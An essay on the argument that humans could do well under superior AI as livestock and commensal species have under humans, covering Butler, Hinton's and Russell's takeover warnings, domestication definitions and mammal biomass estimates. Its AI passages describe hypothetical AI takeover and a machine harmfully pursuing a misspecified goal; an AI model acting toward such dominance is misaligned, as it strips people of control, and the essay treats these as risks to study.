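# Domesticated and commensal species under human dominance, and what they suggest about humans beside superior AI

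## The argument that humans could thrive under AI as animals have under humans

People largely decide what cattle, sheep, goats and pigs eat, which of them breed and when they die. Yet these species are among the most numerous large animals alive, and the chicken is the most numerous bird. Tigers and gorillas, whose feeding and breeding humans mostly leave alone, are rare. The argument from domestication is that if animals far less capable than humans have multiplied under human control, then perhaps humans could do well beside artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves. An English sheep farmer in New Zealand published a version of this argument in 1863, before the electronic computer existed.

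A species is domesticated if living with humans for many generations has caused it to evolve, usually while humans controlled its breeding. Biologists dispute the exact definition. The Human Progress essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* uses a simple definition, under which an animal is domesticated if humans decide which individuals mate. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

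A commensal species lives off human settlements, stores or waste, though nobody keeps it or wants it there. House mice and brown rats are familiar examples. Ecologists often use the word more strictly, for a species that does its host no harm, a definition that would exclude rats.

A dominant agent is one that can decide whether and how another party lives, even if it doesn't use that power. Humans are the dominant agent for dairy cows, whose daily lives they control, and for gorillas in forests that they could cut down but have not. A superior AI is an AI, or a population of AIs, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. It need not be a dominant agent, since it could in principle have no power over humans.

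### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) reached New Zealand in October 1859, about when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and ran sheep in the province of Canterbury. He read Darwin there and began writing about the theory for the *Press*, the Christchurch newspaper. In a dialogue of December 1862, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker uses the livestock around him to explain natural selection. He says that 500 ewes soon become 5,000 sheep in favourable conditions, and that careful culling improves the flock. Darwin thought the dialogue accurate enough to recommend to a magazine editor in England.

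Six months later the *Press* printed Butler's *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". Butler began by noting that machines had advanced quickly, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, while plants and animals had changed slowly. He then asked what creature would succeed humans as masters of the earth, and answered that humans were building it themselves. They were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for people. He predicted that over the ages humans would find themselves "the inferior race".

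In this argument, humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". They would go on existing, even improve, and probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state.

Butler gave two reasons for expecting this. The first was that people, on the whole, treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness and give them whatever experience shows to be best for them. (He thought animals benefited from people eating meat, too.) The second was that the machines would need humans to feed them, repair them, build their offspring and turn their dead parts into new machines. He compared this to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except humans died and all foreign trade stopped at the same moment, he wrote, the loss of human life would be fearful. He argued that machines would be as badly off or worse without humans,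 and so had as much reason to look after people as people have to look after their herds.

He qualified this by adding that the machines would depend entirely on humans only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was remote, but he noted that machines already helped to make other machines and that people had every incentive to push the process further.

After forecasting a comfortable life for humans under the machines, Butler ended abruptly by calling for "war to the death" against them and the destruction of every machine of every sort. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he added, that only proved human servitude had already begun. He objected in these last lines to being a servant at all, and did not retract his forecast of kind treatment.

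It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, and his views changed. Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that his second letter, from 1865, treated machines as extensions of the human body and emphasized how they might benefit human evolution. By 1872 he feared that machines were living as parasites on their makers, and that people who relied on them would degenerate.

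That later view appears in the satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler says in the preface that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel describes a remote country whose people have destroyed their machines, and its narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Butler reused the comparison with the horse and the dog almost word for word in the treatise, but its fictional writer attributes the view to other people, the many who "seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", and regards their willingness as the danger.

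The promises are also weaker. There is now only "reason to hope" that the machines will treat people kindly. They will rule people "with a rod of iron", though they will not eat them, and will need them only "in a great measure". The treatise also admits that turning back would cause suffering. The human population has grown because of steam power, and suddenly losing it would be like doubling the population without adding food. People must therefore choose between a good deal of suffering at once and a gradual decline until they rank beside the machines as the beasts of the field now rank beside humans.

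In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers before long, and that people should then expect them to take control in the way Butler's novel *Erewhon* mentions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) quotes the lecture in *Human Compatible*, in a chapter on the dangers of highly capable AI. He reads Butler as ambivalent, mocking the Erewhonians for letting a clever philosopher persuade them to give up their machines, but portraying their society without machines as harmonious, productive and close to idyllic.

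### The argument in five steps

The following list sets out Butler's reasoning, which he never put in list form, and extends it to animals he left out.

1. Some species have multiplied greatly under human dominance.
2. They did so because humans used them, liked them or could not keep them out.
3. So being useful, liked or tolerated is a way to do well under a dominant agent.
4. Humans would stand to a superior AI as these species stand to humans.
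5. So humans could do well beside it.

Butler's letter names horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, all of which people keep on purpose, and his case for kindness rests mainly on the stronger party needing the weaker. Without that need, his reason no longer applies. The five-step version includes a wider range of animals, which adds two other routes. People keep lapdogs for company rather than work, and rats have spread with human settlement even though almost nobody wants them. Similarly, a superior AI with no use for human labour might still be fond of people, or might find that removing them was more trouble than it was worth.

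The conclusion in step 5, that humans could do well, is also weaker than Butler's claim that they would probably be better off. It leaves open how likely humans are to do well and how many of them would.

### The chicken and the gorilla

Two of the best-known researchers in AI see the same relation between humans and animals as a warning. Geoffrey Hinton worked for about fifty years on artificial neural networks, the technique behind current AI systems, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In a profile in Time (2023), he said he expected AI to become smarter than humans and take over. He said that anyone who wants to know what that feels like should "ask a chicken".

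Hinton gave the same advice in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a podcast interview where the surrounding conversation makes his meaning clearer. He had just said that nobody could stop a superintelligent machine from getting rid of humans if it wanted to, so research should aim to build machines that never want to. The host, Steven Bartlett, offered a comparison with his French bulldog, which has no idea where its owner goes in the morning or what he does there. Hinton agreed that the gap in intelligence would be like that.

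Asked how the weaker party could be safe in that position, Hinton pointed to mothers and babies rather than suggesting that it make itself useful. This was the one case he could offer of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. He said it works because evolution has made a baby's crying unbearable to its mother. Bartlett objected that this is not true of every mother, and Hinton conceded that bad things happen where it fails. Later in the interview, he imagined a dim chief executive whose brilliant assistant makes all his ideas work. Everyone is content in the good version, but in the bad one the assistant asks why the company needs the executive.

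Russell compares humans beside superior AI to gorillas beside humans. In an interview published as Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he asked listeners to imagine being a gorilla and to consider whether their ancestors should have produced humans. He thought that, from the gorilla's side, it had not been such a great idea. *Human Compatible* calls this the gorilla problem. Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for the *Times* of London when the book came out, quotes its central claim that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's article adapted from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, says much the same of chimpanzees and also mentions the species that humans have already wiped out.

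Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. Humans are going to build systems more intelligent than themselves, he reasons, so they have to find a way to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Power in this sense does not require cruelty. Humans gained control over whether gorillas survive without setting out to harm them.

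Russell does not claim the comparison is exact. He told Edge that gorillas did not consciously design humans, whereas humans will design their machines. He also resisted Fortson's suggestion that machines would treat people as people have treated lesser species. The danger he describes in *Human Compatible* comes from machines that very competently pursue objectives that humans have specified badly. In one example, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification, and it does so through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The Human Progress essay goes further and rejects the comparison, arguing that natural selection produced gorillas and humans but does not produce AI.

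The choice of animal changes what the comparison implies. Chickens satisfy the first two steps of the argument as fully as any species could, since they are useful to people and enormously numerous. Hinton did not say what a chicken would answer, but he plainly did not expect contentment, so his remark bears on what "do well" means in step 3. Gorillas raise a different difficulty. They are neither domesticated nor commensal, and humans have never needed them, so their history falls outside the first three steps. If humans came to stand in the same relation to a superior AI as gorillas now do to humans, step 4 would be false, and the success of cattle and dogs would not be evidence about human prospects.

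### Which steps are about facts and which about values

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims. Anyone can check step 1, at least roughly, by counting animals, and archaeology, genetics and farming records provide evidence about step 2. Step 4 is also a factual claim, but it concerns a situation that has not yet arisen. It contains three separate predictions: that a superior AI would become a dominant agent, that it would find humans useful, likeable or hard to remove, and that this would affect its conduct as it has affected human conduct.

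Step 3 makes a value judgment when it moves from "multiplied" to "do well". A person could accept every figure for the world's chickens and still deny that chickens are doing well, because the figures count animals and don't measure what their lives are like. Butler saw that population size was not enough, so his letter asserts that people treat their animals kindly. That assertion depends partly on facts about how the animals live and what they feel, but whether a short life with some suffering is better than no life at all is a question of values.

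Step 5 has the same difficulty and a further one. The Erewhonian treatise criticises people who expect the machines to treat them kindly and give them a better life than they have now, but its writer still calls such a future dishonourable. Someone could hold that judgement even if every horse and dog were happy, because it concerns the standing of people who live at another's discretion.

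## What makes a species domesticated or commensal

Some biologists define domestication as a relationship that benefits both humans and the other species. By that definition, domesticated animals necessarily do well under humans, so evidence about how chickens actually live could not count against step 3 of the argument. Others leave benefit out and consider only how a population has evolved, or whether it could survive without people. The choice of definition also affects which species count as domesticated, and the definitions researchers have proposed since 2015 differ even on the horse and the house cat.

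### Five definitions

In *Core questions in domestication research*, the archaeologist Zeder (2015) defined domestication as a lasting mutualism, a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. One partner gains a large influence over the other's reproduction and care, and so secures a steadier supply of something it wants. The other gains an advantage over members of its species that stay outside the relationship. Zeder distinguished domestication from farming and herd management, which people can practise without domesticating anything.

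*What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) gives a narrower definition. It also requires a mutualism, but one species must control the other's fitness (its success in surviving and leaving offspring) to get resources or services from it. The definition does not depend on human intentions, so ants that grow fungus for food have domesticated the fungus. Humans are not domesticated by this definition, because no other species controlled their fitness while they evolved.

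Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, recount the argument that followed. Charles Clement, who studies Amazonian crops, objected that domestication does not need control, and Purugganan answered that control separates it from other mutualisms. Purugganan's answer did not persuade Spengler and colleagues. They ask whether some acacia trees have domesticated the ants that live in their hollow thorns, since neither the trees nor the ants can do without the other.

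In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject both control and mutualism as tests of domestication. Control fails because 76 to 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and free-living pigs, goats and donkeys thrive despite determined efforts to cull them. Mutualism is very hard to prove because it requires adding up every effect each species has on the other. For example, farming gave people more carbohydrate but also worse teeth and vitamin deficiencies, and the measles virus most likely came from a cattle disease.

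They propose instead that domestication is evolution in response to a human-made niche, the living conditions that humans create. A population is domestic if it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche, because its deaths there would exceed its births. Their scale has five categories, starting with populations that thrive only where people leave the land undisturbed, such as the wolves of northern Canada. "Human exploiters" near the other end, such as red foxes, grow more numerous near people but would persist if people vanished. Only the last category, populations that would die out without them, counts as domestic.

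Spengler and colleagues define domestication most broadly, as any heritable change in a population's traits that results from interactions with humans. They broke about fifty published definitions down into nine conditions, including ownership, intentional breeding and benefit to humans, and kept only two, that the change be heritable and that it occur across a population. Their definition covers rats, garden weeds and city birds, as well as game animals that have evolved smaller horns because trophy hunters shoot those with the largest.

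In *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, Kohl (2025) gives the fifth definition, returning to what he regards as the core of Darwin's idea. A population is under domestication if it provides people with a service or resource and evolves to provide more of it. The selection can be deliberate or not.

The table applies the five definitions to the same animals. Lord and colleagues discuss all of these species, but most of the other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions, not judgments by the researchers who wrote them.

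| | Lasting mutualism (Zeder) | Control of fitness (Purugganan) | Cannot live outside a human-made niche (Lord) | Any evolution caused by humans (Spengler) | Evolution for human use (Kohl) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler (meat) chickens | Yes | Yes | Only by descent from other chickens | Yes | Yes |
| Racehorses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| House cats in Europe | Probably | Doubtful, as most choose their mates | Yes | Yes | If they evolved to be more useful |
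| Cats living wild in Australia | Not any longer | Not any longer | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Bed bugs | No | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| House sparrows | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honeybees | Where beekeepers breed them | Where beekeepers breed them | No, while they can nest in trees | Where humans have changed them | Where they evolved to be more useful |

### The dispute over bed bugs and broilers

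Kohl writes in his letter that, under Lord and colleagues' definition, bed bugs and house sparrows are domesticated, while racing horses and broiler chickens are not.

He is right about the horses. Lord and colleagues say that horses are not domestic, because free-living herds sustain themselves without people. He overstates the case on broilers. Breeders have selected these birds so strongly for growth that they reproduce poorly unless people manage their feeding closely. Lord and colleagues conclude that nobody can place such a population on the scale by itself, not that it is wild. In *Evolving around humans*, the supplement to their paper, Lord, Larson and colleagues explain that a captive group takes the status of the self-sustaining population it belongs to. Poodles are domestic because dogs are, and broilers would likewise be domestic if chickens are.

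Kohl's other main objection is harder to answer. Camera traps that ran for 4,000 nights in a forested Mediterranean area with scattered farms recorded cats only at farms still in use, and Lord and colleagues found no self-sustaining cat population in Eurasia away from people. In Australia, where cats have no natural competitors, they live even in the Gibson Desert. So European cats are domestic and some Australian cats are not, even though the first cats brought to Australia had not evolved on the way. Honeybees nest in both hollow trees and human structures, so they would become domestic if people felled the trees and the bees found no other natural home.

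Lord and colleagues accept these consequences. They say that domestication, like any evolutionary process, depends on environment as well as genes. But they define domestication as evolution, and the role of environment doesn't explain how a population can become domestic without evolving at all.

Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, make the same point with a case from upstate New York. When Spengler was growing up there, he often saw cats deep in the forest. Conservation has since brought back the coyotes, and cats are now rarely seen in those woods. By Lord and colleagues' rule, protecting coyotes has made the local cats more domestic. Spengler and Oliveira also find the treatment of horses inconsistent, since wild-living horses, like cats, persist where people have exterminated the large predators.

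Spengler and Oliveira's own definition avoids these puzzles, but another group of critics complained that it effectively abolishes the difference between domesticated species and those that merely live around people. Spengler and Oliveira replied that this was "largely correct". They expect most life on Earth to be domesticated before long.

These disagreements over definition affect the argument from domestication. Butler's horses, dogs, cattle and sheep all fit Kohl's definition, which depends on usefulness. Rats and sparrows, which spread because people could not keep them out, count as domesticated only under Lord's and Spengler's definitions. If a deer population whose antlers have shrunk under hunting is domesticated, then calling a species domesticated no longer implies that it has gained anything from humans.

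### Three routes into domestication

Researchers commonly describe three ways an animal population can become domesticated. In one, the commensal route, animals come to human settlements for food or shelter and adapt to living there before anyone tries to keep them. Chickens, nearly all of which are now raised for food, are an example. Lord and colleagues report that the spread of dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, and that chickens took more than 500 years to become part of human diets.

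People domesticated goats by the prey route. Hunters began to choose which goats to kill, and over generations they moved from managing wild herds to controlling what the goats ate and which of them bred.

On the directed route, people set out to capture and breed a wild animal for some purpose. Donkeys, wanted for carrying loads, are the usual example. The method often fails. In the largest deliberate attempt to domesticate zebras, the great majority died within a year without breeding. Lord and colleagues argue that domestication takes many generations, so the attempt ended too soon to test the common conclusion that zebras resist it. The attempt showed only that zebras are harder to keep in captivity than horses.

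The commensal route, unlike the prey and directed routes, does not need a partner that acts deliberately. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a case that involves no humans. Longfin damselfish tend patches of algae on coral reefs and drive other fish away. Small shrimps gather in these patches for safety, and their waste fertilises the algae.

Even herders who deliberately choose which animals to keep may not intend to change the species. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people keep their best animals and kill the worst "without a thought for altering the breed".

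### Breeding foxes for tameness

On any of these routes, an animal that panics or bites when people come near is likely to leave fewer offspring than a calm one. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev suspected that selection for calmness could by itself explain many of the other traits that domesticated mammals seem to share, such as floppy ears, patchy coats and shorter snouts. In 1959 he began to test the idea in Siberia on silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that Soviet farms kept for fur.

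The experiment started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In each generation the researchers bred only the friendliest animals, about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females, and they occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the work from early on, describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Staff offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. The foxes had little other contact with people, so that a high score would reflect inheritance more than upbringing. Trut later bred a line of aggressive foxes for comparison, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*.

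By the sixth generation, some foxes wagged their tails at people, licked their hands and whined when the people left. Trut and a co-author write in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that these "elite" animals made up 2 percent of the tame line then and about 70 percent decades later. To check whether the difference was genetic, the team transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

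The foxes' bodies changed too. *Human Social Evolution*, a review of the idea that humans domesticated themselves, lists shorter legs, tails and snouts, floppy ears, curly tails, new coat patterns, less strictly seasonal mating and a less active stress-hormone system. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome. One proposed cause is a shortage of neural crest cells, embryonic cells that develop into pigment cells, parts of the face and the glands that release adrenaline. If selection for calm animals favoured those with fewer or less active neural crest cells, the other changes could be side effects.

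Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) challenged this account in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. The founding foxes were descended from animals on fur farms in eastern Canada, rather than taken from the wild. Breeders there had already selected foxes for decades, and some of the traits credited to Belyaev's experiment had first appeared on those farms. Lord and colleagues also concluded that the evidence for a syndrome across domesticated animals was weak.

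The skull study supports this. It found that the tame foxes had skulls similar to those of farm foxes not selected for tameness, and that both groups differed more clearly from wild foxes. Life on the farms, or breeding before 1959, therefore seems to have changed the skull more than selection for tameness did.

Wright and colleagues defended the syndrome in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, arguing that the critics' criteria were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domesticated animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that a universal set of traits was an intriguing hypothesis without enough data to support it. An earlier review, *The taming of the neural crest*, had found the full set of traits in dogs but only some of them in most other domesticated mammals.

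Later work has not settled the matter. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, measured raccoons in photographs taken by the public and found that urban raccoons had shorter snouts than rural ones. This difference fits the domestication syndrome and arose without anyone breeding the raccoons, but photographs cannot show whether it is inherited. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that domesticated animals share certain changes and attributes them to disruption in how their wild ancestors competed for mates and reproduced.

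The experiment is strong evidence that selection can make foxes friendly within a few generations, but much weaker evidence that tameness brings a fixed set of bodily changes. Whether the foxes are now domesticated depends on the definition. They meet Spengler and colleagues' definition because humans have caused heritable changes in their behaviour. Lord and colleagues point out that foxes that escape from fur farms can still thrive in the wild, and they distinguish adaptation to a cage from domestication.

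### Tame, feral, commensal and parasitic

A tame animal has lost its fear of people during its own lifetime, and its young will not inherit the change. People caught many working elephants in the wild and tamed them. A barn cat that nobody handled as a kitten may run from everyone, yet it belongs to the same domesticated population as pet cats.

In everyday speech, a feral animal is one from domesticated stock that lives without an owner. Bermuda, for example, has had a self-sustaining population of wild-living chickens since at least the mid-1980s, according to *Microbiota profiles and intestinal immunity in Bermuda feral chickens*. Lord and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They count a barn cat that lives on farm mice and scraps as domestic, and call a population feral only once it has evolved to no longer need people, as the dingo did after its dog ancestors reached Australia. Spengler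 and colleagues hold that even these populations remain domesticated, because evolution does not reverse.

"Commensal" and "parasitic" describe who gains and who loses. A parasite gains at its host's expense, whereas a commensal in the strict sense leaves its host unharmed. Under some definitions, a species of either kind can also be domesticated. Lord and colleagues, for example, class the bed bug as both a parasite and probably domestic.

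A species can also move between these categories while its behaviour stays much the same. Rye probably began as a weed in fields of other cereals, and farmers in some places still treat it as one. Spengler and colleagues use such cases to argue against any definition of domestication that requires a species to be useful to people. They ask whether rats would suddenly become domesticated if people began eating them regularly.

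### Dependence, altered evolution and benefit

All five definitions require that contact with humans has altered a population's evolution. Most also involve dependence on humans. Lord and colleagues make dependence their only test. Zeder and Purugganan require that humans take over an animal's care or control its breeding, which is likely to make the animal dependent. Spengler and colleagues leave dependence out of their definition.

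Dependence on humans and adaptation to them do not always go together. *What do we owe feral animals?* describes a scheme that sorts animals by their degree of each. Farm animals score high on both. Polar bears losing their sea ice now depend on human decisions but have not adapted to people at all, while wolves returning to Europe have adapted to human surroundings and depend on people very little.

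Neither dependence nor altered evolution implies that the animals are better off. Even definitions that require a mutualism do not imply this, because biologists measure the benefits of a mutualism in fitness. A population benefits if its members leave more surviving offspring than they otherwise would, whatever their lives are like. Selection by humans does not always favour fitness either. Dog breeders who prized deformed skeletons have produced dogs that, as Lord and colleagues note, rarely bear healthy pups without a vet.

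## How much of the living world is livestock, crops and pets

The world's cattle weigh more than its people. Ecologists often compare species of different sizes by biomass, the total live weight of a group's members. The biomass of all mammals is about 1,100 million tonnes (Mt). Livestock and pets make up 59 percent of that, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

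These shares come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), the first global census of wild mammals by weight. The bird figures below come from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), an earlier survey of all life. Both studies are from Ron Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel.

| Group | Live weight (Mt) | Basis of the estimate |
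|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 420 | Livestock statistics |
| Humans | 390 | Population statistics |
| Other livestock mammals | 210 | Livestock statistics |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 (20 to 80) | Population reports for most species |
| Poultry | 30 | Livestock statistics |
| Wild land mammals | 20 (13 to 38) | Reports for 6 percent of species, a model for the rest |
| Dogs | 20 | Regional estimates, including strays |
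| Wild birds | 11 (5 to 24) | Two extrapolations that disagree |
| Cats | 2 | Rough estimate |

Cattle account for 38 percent of the weight of all mammals. Buffalo add 6 percent and sheep 4 percent. Pigs and goats add about 3 percent each, as do horses and donkeys combined. Farmed pigs weigh about 40 million tonnes, as much as all whales, seals and dolphins and nearly twice as much as all wild land mammals. Dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, and cats together weigh more than all the elephants of the African savanna.

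All these are weights of animals alive at one time. Many more pass through farms in a year, especially chickens, which farmers slaughter young.

### How to weigh a species

The method for people and domesticated animals is to multiply a head count by an average weight. For humans, the researchers took the United Nations population figure for 2021 and an average of 50 kg, which is low for an adult but reasonable once children are included:

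7.95 billion people × 50 kg ≈ 398 Mt

The sum for dogs has the same form:

987 million dogs × 22 kg ≈ 22 Mt

Greenspoon and colleagues round this to 20 Mt. (Our World in Data's page mistakenly prints the count as 987 billion. That many dogs would weigh about twenty times as much as all mammals together.) The dog count is uncertain because it includes strays and village dogs. About a quarter of the total comes from assuming that rural China has one dog for every 2.9 people. Our World in Data found other published counts of 700 to 900 million and thinks the true weight is between 15 and 20 Mt.

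For livestock, the researchers used 2018 head counts from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) and average weights for each region. The human and livestock totals are fairly reliable because governments count people and farm animals, and because average weights don't vary much. If the average person weighed 55 kg instead of 50, the human total would rise by only a tenth.

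### Why the wild figures are uncertain

Nobody counts most wild animals. Greenspoon and colleagues found global population reports for 392 land mammal species, about 6 percent of the total. Nearly all the reports came from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of extinction risk. These species tend to be large, so they account for 12 million of the estimated 22 million tonnes of wild land mammals.

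The team estimated the total mass of each of 4,413 other species using a statistical model trained on the 392. The model predicted how densely a species lives from its body size, range, diet, extinction risk and the group of mammals it belongs to. The team then multiplied that density by the area of suitable habitat and the average weight of an animal. They tested the model by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the known species. Its typical error was a factor of about five, and about ten for the simpler version they used on animals under a kilogram.

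Errors that size make the figure for any one species nearly useless. They matter less in a sum over thousands of species, where overestimates offset underestimates. But if the model's errors are mostly in one direction, adding more species does not help.

The ecologist Luca Santini and two co-authors argued that the census systematically and greatly underestimates the weight of wild mammals. They considered Red List reports unsuitable for the purpose, so they multiplied population densities that biologists had measured in the field by the size of each species' range. This gave about 55 Mt for 158 species, more than double the census figure for all wild land mammals.

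Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, argued that field densities tend to be high because biologists mostly study animals where they are plentiful. About 85 percent of the 55 Mt came from ten large species, which experts already monitor closely. Santini's method gave ten times the accepted number of blue wildebeest and implied that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1.

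The reply is convincing about wildebeest and kangaroos, but it does not show that the census is right about the thousands of species nobody has counted. Even the census's kangaroo figure may be low. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight…* (2025) notes that the figure dates from 2011 and covers only areas with commercial kangaroo hunting.

Livestock would far outweigh wild mammals even if the disputed estimate were much too low. If wild land mammals weighed 100 Mt, nearly five times the estimate, wild mammals on land and at sea would make up about 12 percent of all mammal weight instead of 5 percent, and cattle alone would still weigh three times as much as they do.

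Several of the wild species with the largest total weight have also done well around people. Ten species make up about 40 percent of the weight of wild land mammals, led by the white-tailed deer at 2.7 Mt and the wild boar at 1.9 Mt, a figure that includes the feral pigs of Australia and North America. Greenspoon and colleagues note that deer have probably gained from the loss of wolves, and that people in some places cull both deer and boar as pests. The census excludes black rats, brown rats and house mice because they live densely around people.

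### Chickens and wild birds

Poultry, mostly chickens, weigh about 30 Mt. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild birds weigh 11 Mt, the geometric mean of two estimates (the square root of their product). The first estimate, 24 Mt, multiplies the midpoint of a published range of 200 to 400 billion birds by an average weight of 80 grams, which is based on British birds. The second, 5 Mt, extrapolates from the weights and densities of about 900 species to all the rest.

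Poultry probably outweigh wild birds, but the evidence is much weaker than for mammals. The ratio is six to one by one method and only five to four by the other, and Our World in Data concludes that poultry are heavier despite the uncertainty. That may be too confident, because it also cites a later study that estimated 50 billion wild birds, with a range from 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion. At 80 grams each, 2.1 trillion birds would weigh 168 Mt, more than five times as much as all poultry. Other ornithologists objected that the range is too wide to be informative about the size of bird populations.

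### The change since 1850

In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Greenspoon and others in Milo's laboratory estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 Mt in the 1850s, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined. The total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 Mt.

Accounts of this research often quote a 70 percent fall in biomass but differ on which animals it describes. The study's abstract gives the figure for marine mammals only. The press release, Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), applies it to all wild mammals, which it says fell from 200 to 60 million tonnes (Mt). The percentage falls for the two groups are close enough to explain the confusion. Marine mammals fell from about 130 to 40 Mt, or 69 percent. Wild land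 mammals fell from about 50 to 20 Mt, according to Pinnock's *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* (2025). Together they fell by two thirds.

The decline at sea is better documented, because the team could model whale populations from whalers' catch records. On land, Pinnock reports, the researchers had past population figures for only 37 large species. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) explains that they assumed no change since 1850 for species without records. That assumption probably hides some losses. The African elephant is among the species with records, and in 1850 elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now.

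The total weight of humans increased about eightfold over the same period, from 50 to 420 Mt in the newer study. There are nearly seven times as many people, and the average person is about 30 percent heavier. Domesticated mammals increased fivefold and cattle fourfold.

### More mammals than before

Since the 1850s, the biomass of humans and domesticated mammals has grown by about 900 Mt, while that of wild mammals has fallen by perhaps 140 Mt. Most of that loss was at sea and caused by whaling, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals.

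Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of mammals has risen about fourfold since 1850, but its starting figure of 250 Mt leaves out whales and other marine mammals. With them included, the total rose from about 400 to 1,100 Mt, or nearly threefold. Bar-On and colleagues also report a fourfold rise, but measure it from before the extinctions of large land mammals that began about 50,000 years ago.

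To feed the extra weight of livestock, farmers raised the yield of their land with synthetic fertiliser, fossil fuel and more productive crop varieties. They also cleared land and stocked it with more animals than would live there in the wild. The larger food supply allowed the total weight of cattle to grow by far more than wild mammals had lost. Livestock still displaced some wild land animals, because pasture and feed crops take up land and water that those animals would otherwise use.

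### How many wild animals there were before farming

By 1850 people had been killing large animals for tens of thousands of years. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructs the population histories of 139 surviving large species from their DNA. It finds declines in 91 percent of them and estimates that the total weight of large animals has fallen by 92 to 95 percent over the past 50,000 years. It attributes these losses to the spread of humans, which fits the timing better than climate does.

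The total weight of those earlier animals is hard to establish. Bar-On and colleagues relied on a 2008 estimate by the palaeobiologist Anthony Barnosky. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* that this estimate is several times too low. They read Barnosky's figure as about 200 Mt and offer two reasons to prefer 700 or 800 Mt.

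One line of evidence is methane, which grazing animals give off. A 2016 study of air bubbles trapped in old ice used a figure of about 800 Mt for the plant-eaters of the late Ice Age, and Manzano and colleagues consider it consistent with the methane record. The other is their own calculation. They estimate that some 62 million square kilometres of land could support open, grazed country, and they assign it 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre, a density found in several African reserves. Adding one tonne per square kilometre for most of the remaining land gives a total of about 700 Mt. If that is right, today's livestock outweigh the wild herds of the past by only a modest margin.

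Manzano and colleagues' estimate has the same weakness that Greenspoon's group saw in Santini's, because it applies densities from places rich in animals to very large areas. Their evidence on particular regions is harder to dismiss. They cite a density for the American plains bison before 1800 that implies about 32 Mt over its whole range. That is large compared with an estimate of 50 Mt for all the world's wild land mammals in 1850, even allowing for hunting in between. Livestock has certainly grown since 1850, but the claim that the earth now carries several times more large animals than it ever did naturally is much less certain.

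### Crops, and the rest of life

Mammals make up a very small share of the mass of all living things. Bar-On and colleagues measure life by its carbon content, which is about a sixth of live weight for mammals, and estimate the total at 550 billion tonnes. Plants account for 450 billion tonnes and animals for about 2 billion, mostly fish and arthropods such as insects and crustaceans. Livestock account for about 0.1 billion tonnes, or roughly one part in 5,000 of the total.

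Crops hold about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, which is a hundred times as much as livestock but only about 2 percent of the carbon in all plants. Their share is small partly because most plant matter is wood. A field of wheat contains far less carbon than the forest it may have replaced. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total weight of plants has roughly halved since civilisation began.

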